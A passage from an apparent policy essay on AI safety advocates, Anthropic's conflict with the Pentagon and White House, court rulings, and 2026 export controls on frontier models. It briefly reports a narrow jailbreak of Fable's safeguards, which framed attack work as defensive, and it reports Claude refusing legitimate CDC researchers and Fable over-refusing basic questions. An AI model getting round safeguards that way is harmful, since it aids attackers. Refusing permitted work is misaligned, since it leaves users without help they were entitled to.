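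Zhang also tested whether people would act on their distrust. While the Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading, the survey offered everyone articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants. In the control group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s articles. The endorsement cut that share by 14.2 percentage points, or 38%. It did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump, even on the pandemic.

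*Nature*'s endorsement also reduced trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, about 15% to 25% as much as their trust in *Nature* fell. Zhang cautions that this may happen only with a journal famous enough to represent science as a whole. Anthropic may represent AI safety in a similar way, so other advocates have some reason to worry about what its founders say and whom they fund.

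The study is most relevant to endorsements and alliances, and much less so to private advice, testing or support for a single measure. Zhang contrasts it with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, who found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating particular policies. An advocate who backs export controls or a testing order is more like those scientists than like *Nature*. The study also measured the reactions of ordinary people, and an official who needs to know whether a model can break into banks may care less than they do about the tester's politics. It tested only an endorsement of a Democrat, so it's only a reasonable guess that Democrats would react similarly to an endorsement of Trump. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and many people in real life would never hear of the endorsement.

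The loss of trust also depended on surprise. It was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely as among those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. If the same is true for AI, a well-known Democrat who criticises Trump again loses little trust on the right. Tom Brown's gifts to Republican causes may have reduced trust more on the left, because he had earlier donated to Democrats and Bernie Sanders.

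### The conciliatory statement of October 2025

Anthropic's quarrel with the White House became public on 13 October 2025, when its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, shared an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. The dispute was partly about state laws, as Axios explains. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the moratorium failed, the company endorsed a major AI bill in California.

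Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere, but sincere people can still benefit from the rules they ask for. Still, Sacks was poorly placed to make the charge, because he and others on the White House AI team came from technology interests with money of their own at stake. Within days he also turned from Anthropic's motives to its loyalties, saying that it had positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and stayed away from White House technology events.

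On 21 October Amodei published the statement that 404 Media mocked as obvious. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, he said that the company had federal contracts, had backed the AI Action Plan, had hired senior former Trump officials and, like the administration, preferred a national AI standard. He quoted Vice President Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that it "perfectly captures our view". But he did not give way on state laws, saying Anthropic would keep supporting California's efforts because it could not wait for Congress.

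The statement doesn't seem to have won much goodwill. Four months later Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, in the dispute that led to the supply-chain designation. But that dispute was about military contracts, and relations might have been even worse without the statement.

Quoting the vice president probably didn't lose Anthropic much support among AI safety supporters either, because its critics among them already had a more basic objection, that it was building AI at all. A few days before the statement appeared, Albergotti quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that the company's employees were genuinely concerned but thought their example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was kinder, but he also thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

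### The pacing essay of September 2026

Amodei was much less conciliatory in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. He argued that developers must improve AI models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. Babel's *Trump called fears about the development of AI a hoax* summarises his three steps: review of the most powerful models by independent experts, common security standards among democracies, and an agreement with authoritarian states on following the rules. Altman and Musk both agreed that AI development should slow down. Sacks questioned whether the companies' motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*.

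Trump replied on 14 September with at least five posts about AI. He denied the danger and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". In a post quoted by indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, he also blamed the "Hoax" on "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared it to their supposed global warming scam. Yet the call to slow down had come that weekend from the heads of three AI companies, including Musk, who had been a close adviser to Trump. Advocates can't keep an issue free of party labels just by being careful, because a president can attach a label himself. Comparing AI to climate change also links it to an issue on which the parties have long disagreed, which is one of the triggers that Jacobson and colleagues describe.

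The label hasn't stuck to everyone. On 15 September Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders both warned a gathering in Washington that AI companies were endangering human interests. Tom Brown's call with Lutnick and Michael took place the same day, only three days after the essay. The call is good evidence of continued access to officials, but not of influence over them. Michael had publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone. Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the midterms, so he may have been at least as interested in the company's public statements as in the risks.

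Trump's allies then turned on Amodei. The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Amodei had helped build the movement's network. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, the adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and civil-rights-style protections for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

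Anthropic had spent years distancing itself from effective altruism. Amodei has insisted that he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Distancing themselves did not protect them, and it may also have annoyed some effective altruists, who were now being attacked over an essay most of them had nothing to do with. The movement has critics among Democrats too. One donor to the party, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

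Altman had agreed with Amodei's essay, but Amodei became the target. Altman had reportedly met Trump backstage at a Republican convention two days before the essay appeared, and sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. This is some evidence that good relations with the president protect people who later say something he dislikes. But Amodei may have become the target simply because he wrote the essay.

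### A break-even calculation

Whether engagement is worth these costs depends partly on what it does to the chances of different policies. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that engaging with the executive raises the chance of a voluntary testing order from 30% to 40%, but alienates enough people to lower the chance of a binding law from 20% to 17%. Let O be the value of the order and L the value of the law. Engagement then pays only if:

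0.10 × O > 0.03 × L

That is true only if the law is worth less than about 3.3 times as much as the order. The limit moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Assumption | Order's chance | Law's chance | Engagement pays if the law is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | +10 points | −3 points | 3.3 orders |
| Officials hardly listen | +5 points | −3 points | 1.7 orders |
| Officials listen closely | +20 points | −3 points | 6.7 orders |
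| Few people mind | +10 points | −1 point | 10 orders |
| Many people mind | +10 points | −6 points | 1.7 orders |
| Engagement also wins votes for the law | +10 points | +1 point | any number of orders |

The limit is the same for large and small advocates. A small group might change both chances by only a hundredth as much as a large one, but the ratio between the changes would be the same.

The starting chances don't matter here either, as long as the order and the law are valuable independently of each other. If the law would make the order redundant, they do matter, because the order is then useful only when the law fails. The limit in that case falls slightly, to about 3.1 (treating the two as independent events). If the law had a 60% chance, and engagement cut it to 57%, the limit would be about 1.7. Advocates who think the new Congress has made a binding law likely should therefore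 be less willing to risk it for an order. The limit also halves if the order lasts only half as long as they need.

Someone who thinks like the former Center for AI Policy employee would probably value a binding law more than 3.3 voluntary orders, because a company can ignore the results of a voluntary test. Someone who expects dangerous models to arrive before a law could take effect might not. Nobody can measure this ratio, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much each measure would reduce the danger.

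The law's overall chance is easier to estimate, and forecasters can later check their accuracy. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats to stop many proposals before the 2028 elections. But nobody can observe how much an advocate's engagement changed the chance of an order or a law, because each political situation happens only once. Zhang could measure the effect of an endorsement by showing it to a random half of the participants, but a president's decisions can't be tested that way.

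It is uncertain whether engaging the administration would help or hurt the law's chances. With 56 Democratic senators, a bill would need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. An advocate whom Republicans trust might win some of those votes, but a public ally of Trump might lose the support of the Democrats who would have to write the bill. Advocates can influence which happens, for example by helping officials with the order while openly asking Congress for the law.

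## What Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon cost

The figures in that calculation are invented, but a dispute in early 2026 produced some real ones. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

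### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which no person makes the decision to kill. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

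In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei gave a separate reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. This engineering judgement could change as models improve. The surveillance argument is partly a claim about what the law should forbid, which is more awkward for a supplier to make.

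The Pentagon held that the president and the law, not a software vendor, decide what the armed forces may do. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but a commander can't reasonably wait for a vendor's permission mid-operation. Michael was still making a broader version of the case in November, when, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what many military contractors do. The court record mentions only the two narrower limits, so he was either reading them very broadly or talking about other terms.

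Amodei accepted that a customer is entitled to insist on its own terms, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon had simply accepted his offer, the refusal would have cost Anthropic a contract worth at most about $100 million a year.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic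 "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

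The government's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had it. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

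Some conservatives thought the company had brought this on itself. PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* calls it a "political actor", citing the former Biden officials it hired, its support for candidates who opposed Trump, and Amodei's comparison of a chip sale to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Much of this is accurate, but it doesn't affect whether Claude is safe for soldiers to use, and companies that back the president are political actors too. Amodei gave a similar explanation to his critics' in a staff memo that the press later obtained. He wrote that officials disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits.

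### Lost business and reputation

Federal agencies obeyed quickly. Lin found that nine agencies had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the departments of State, Energy and Homeland Security. Five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took interim steps.

More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the blacklisting meant for them. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in total revenue in 2026. It made this forecast to help win a lawsuit. But even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the average yearly value of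 the Pentagon agreement, so most of the threatened financial harm came from driving away other customers.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, which limited the damage. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost its military contracts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed that figure.

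Investors still backed Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Adevărul describes this as the largest sum any company has raised in a listing. The next morning, Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk, while its shares were falling back towards the offer price. Steve Bannon complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages better.

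The effect on staff is harder to measure. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic for researchers, filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. That suggests the refusal did little harm to the company's reputation among potential hires, and may have improved it. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's risks.

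### How two courts read the same record

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

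On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statutes differ mainly in how they define the risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers "any person". The majority decided that the Pentagon didn't need to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

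| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Blocked by Lin's injunction |
| Hegseth's ban of 27 February | Everyone who does business with the military | Blocked by Lin's injunction |
| Designation under the "adversary" law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked by Lin's injunction |
| Designation under FASCSA | Pentagon contractors and subcontractors | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

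The courts also disagreed about the facts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation. It relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a military operation would break its terms. Lin had considered these incidents much less serious. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second was apparently an executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to the operation.

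Lin's reading of these incidents seems better, because the Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. If unpredictability justifies exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. A developer that puts a safety limit in a military contract therefore takes a legal risk it did not know about in 2025.

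The courts also disagreed about whether officials were punishing Anthropic for its refusal or for what it said. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, its judges wrote that the "impetus" was the company's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum supports their view. He demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it keep quiet, and he made the threat two days before Amodei's public statement. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. Officials probably punished Anthropic because it refused, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. Refusing more quietly might have harmed the company less, but it would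 have attracted fewer allies.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors that rely on Claude for Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts, a risk the government "only had to win once" to create, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain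 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Rivals and advocates

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. Under Hegseth's January instruction, any company that has signed since then was supposed to accept "any lawful use", and the eight companies with agreements for "lawful operational use" appear to have done so. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater" and that much of what the two had said about it was "just straight up lies", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

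Anthropic's refusal meant it did not agree to two uses of Claude, but the Pentagon could still seek the same services elsewhere. The military also kept using Claude, which supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC's reporting in Freedom Bunker. Signing would have left Anthropic little influence over the two uses, because the contract would no longer have mentioned them. An advocate of staying inside could still say that, by refusing, Anthropic gave up its influence over military AI to a company with fewer scruples.

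Anthropic had broad support in court. Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs filed for the company on 22 April alone. The filers included Catholic theologians, former judges, civil-liberties groups, technology trade associations and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta. Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, joined one with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The only brief for the government at that stage came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is aligned with Trump.

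Safety advocates were more divided over Anthropic's earlier choices than over the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz called the Pentagon's demands nonsense. The effective altruist who had wanted Anthropic to cut its ties with Palantir in 2025 objected to its work with the security agencies in general. The refusal did not resolve that objection, because the company was still willing to support cyber attacks and intelligence work. It also did not satisfy people who think Anthropic should not be building frontier models at all.

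The refusal also hurt safety arguments in general. In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models to argue against a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer that warns the public about its technology now has to expect the government to use the warning against it.

### Why the White House met Amodei in April

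On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross at the White House. According to the Greek outlet LiFO, the White House called it an introductory meeting that was "productive and constructive". Neither side announced an end to the dispute or a deal on model access.

The main cause was Mythos, which Anthropic had announced ten days earlier. Some agencies were looking for ways round the ban to assess the danger to their own systems. The Treasury asked how it could proceed, and the White House budget office considered letting agencies use a modified version. Anthropic had made contact easier by briefing senior officials before the release and offering free help securing critical software. Lin's injunction of 26 March probably also helped, because it had suspended the general ban.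 But it explains the timing less well than Mythos does, and many officials still feared that using Anthropic's products would be illegal.

The punishment remained in place after the meeting. In early September, a day after Howard Lutnick spoke about Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Officials punished Anthropic and consulted it in the same year because they resented its terms but needed its models and engineers.

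A non-profit could not count on the same treatment. It would probably be punished less severely, because a group that sells nothing to the government or its contractors has little to lose from a supply-chain designation. But officials would also have less reason to contact it again. METR's scarce expertise in measuring what frontier models can do gives it some leverage, but a group that mainly writes policy papers has almost none.

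The courts would not make up for this. The First Amendment protects a non-profit's criticism as well as a company's, if the non-profit can afford to sue, but a judge can only stop officials from punishing a critic. Judge Lin could not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and no court would make an official take a researcher's advice.

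## How the executive has restricted access to frontier models

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic mainly as a customer. Other parts of the executive have tried to decide who may use a frontier model at all, sometimes by objecting privately and once by issuing an order that cut off everyone's access to two models. They published no criteria for most of these actions, which came after they dropped the one rule on model exports they had inherited.

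### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the files needed to run a model. The controls would have covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The rule also set national limits on sales of advanced chips.

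The legal basis for the AI diffusion rules was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies had 120 days to prepare. The bureau answered common questions in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* and explained there that it wanted the rules to be predictable.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

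The rule would not have stopped foreigners from using American models over the internet, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. In 2026 the administration that had called this rule too burdensome imposed much stricter limits on access.

### The objection to widening Mythos

In April 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos for two reasons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. David Sacks was among those who thought the company had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

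The security worry had some basis, because that same week Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos. The worry about computing power had little to do with safety. The government was complaining as a customer, which was odd because Trump had ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were at the same time exploring an order to bring the company back into government use.

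None of these reports mentions a legal power behind the objection. Anthropic could apparently have gone ahead, but it was trying to mend relations with the White House. The objection doesn't seem to have lasted. By mid-June Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that more than 100 partners had access to Mythos, and a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had always worked closely with the government on adding partners.

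### The cancelled signing

The order Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have replaced private objections like this with a procedure. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the national security law site Lawfare, describes how the plan collapsed. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies the day before the signing ceremony. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, after Sacks's call, when some of the companies' executives were already in the air. One source said Trump "just hates regulation" and regarded the order as something "doomers" wanted.

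Most of the draft dealt with the government's own computer security. The drafters had anticipated Sacks's fear of a compulsory review and added a clause ruling out any mandatory licence.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that, under the plan, a developer that waited 90 days for the government would fall behind one that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a three-month period in which companies released six models. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that the Commerce testing centre had enough staff. But they thought cancelling the order was worse, because officials would go on settling terms case by case. On 26 May they predicted that when a dangerous model appeared, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach, which happened 17 days later.

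### The voluntary review of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which sets up a review in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
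2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Some in the industry had wanted to cut the original 90-day limit to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

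The order rests on the president's authority to direct his own agencies, so it places no duty on developers. The clause against licensing survived, but it gives developers limited protection because it applies only to the section on model review, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore still use its export controls on a model after Trump signed the order. Developers also couldn't sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights.

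Washington analysts mostly thought the order was weak. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. It also objected that Treasury would run a new clearinghouse for software flaws while the offices with the most expertise in computer security would only advise.

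The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while testers and a developer still disagreed. Under the order, the developer could release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary review doesn't cover any developer that declines to take part. CSIS and the research service described the order accurately, but the order was a poor guide to what the executive would do, since the Commerce Department took two models off the market ten days after Trump signed it.

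### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards that Mythos lacks. Anthropic had warned that these were not perfect. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of tasks, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

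Amazon's researchers reported one of these. They got Fable to do what looked like routine defensive work on software, which can also reveal where a program is weak. Andy Jassy called Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, but the White House did not contact Anthropic until the next day.

The two sides give different accounts of that Friday, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected from the press in *The Once and Future Fable 2*. Sources close to Anthropic say that officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. Dario Amodei spoke to about half a dozen officials in three calls, argued that the bypass was narrow, and asked for time and evidence. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official said the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.,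 so there was time for both a 90-minute deadline and hours of argument. The important disagreement is over whether officials gave Anthropic anything specific to fix, and no official has publicly described a specific fix.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable or Mythos.

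The restriction reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. For example, giving controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as sending it to India. Many of Anthropic's own researchers were suddenly in the same position as this engineer.

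Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality that quickly. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, as Greenberg Traurig explains. Other companies had built the models into software that automatically sent requests on behalf of employees and customers whom Anthropic never saw. Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials intended the control to force a complete shutdown.

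### Whether the law allowed it

In the letter, Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for applying that provision to every foreigner in the world.

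The larger doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. A user types a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department had none.

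Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that distillation is like working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the rule on deemed exports still leaves finished programs out, so the mere possibility of slowly extracting something hasn't counted as releasing it.

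Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone attack computer systems. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter names the two models but no particular kind of answer, which makes his theory harder to apply.

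A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably win if it sued, but that suing could end any hope of a settlement.

### How the controls ended

Axios reported that three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were due to meet Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and that the company also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and the White House science adviser. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

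In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

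Anthropic also added safeguards against the bypass Amazon had found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Within days, some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic said some routine coding requests would go to an older model.

The promise about future models matters more than the new safeguards. On 2 June, cooperation with the government was voluntary. By the end of the month, the country's best-known safety-minded developer had agreed to cooperate in return for the removal of a penalty that officials could reimpose.

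### The request to OpenAI

Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed the government what they could do. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Sam Altman posted that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June, but on 1 July Sobhan still described OpenAI's public launch as delayed.

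Set side by side, the measures show that a developer's legal right to refuse has been worth little:

| Measure | Legal basis | Could a developer lawfully refuse? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on model weights, January 2025 | Export control statute | No | Commerce dropped it before anyone had to comply |
| Objection to widening Mythos, April 2026 | None reported | Apparently | Seems to have lapsed by mid-June |
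| Draft order, May 2026 | President's authority over agencies | Yes | Trump cancelled the signing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | President's authority over agencies | Yes | Agencies had until 1 August to set up the review |
| Directive on Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Export control statute, disputed | No | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None reported | Apparently | Officials lifted it around the end of June |

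Anthropic refused an informal request on the afternoon of 12 June and received a binding order within hours. OpenAI's executives knew this when officials approached them with a request two weeks later.

### Security, personality or leverage

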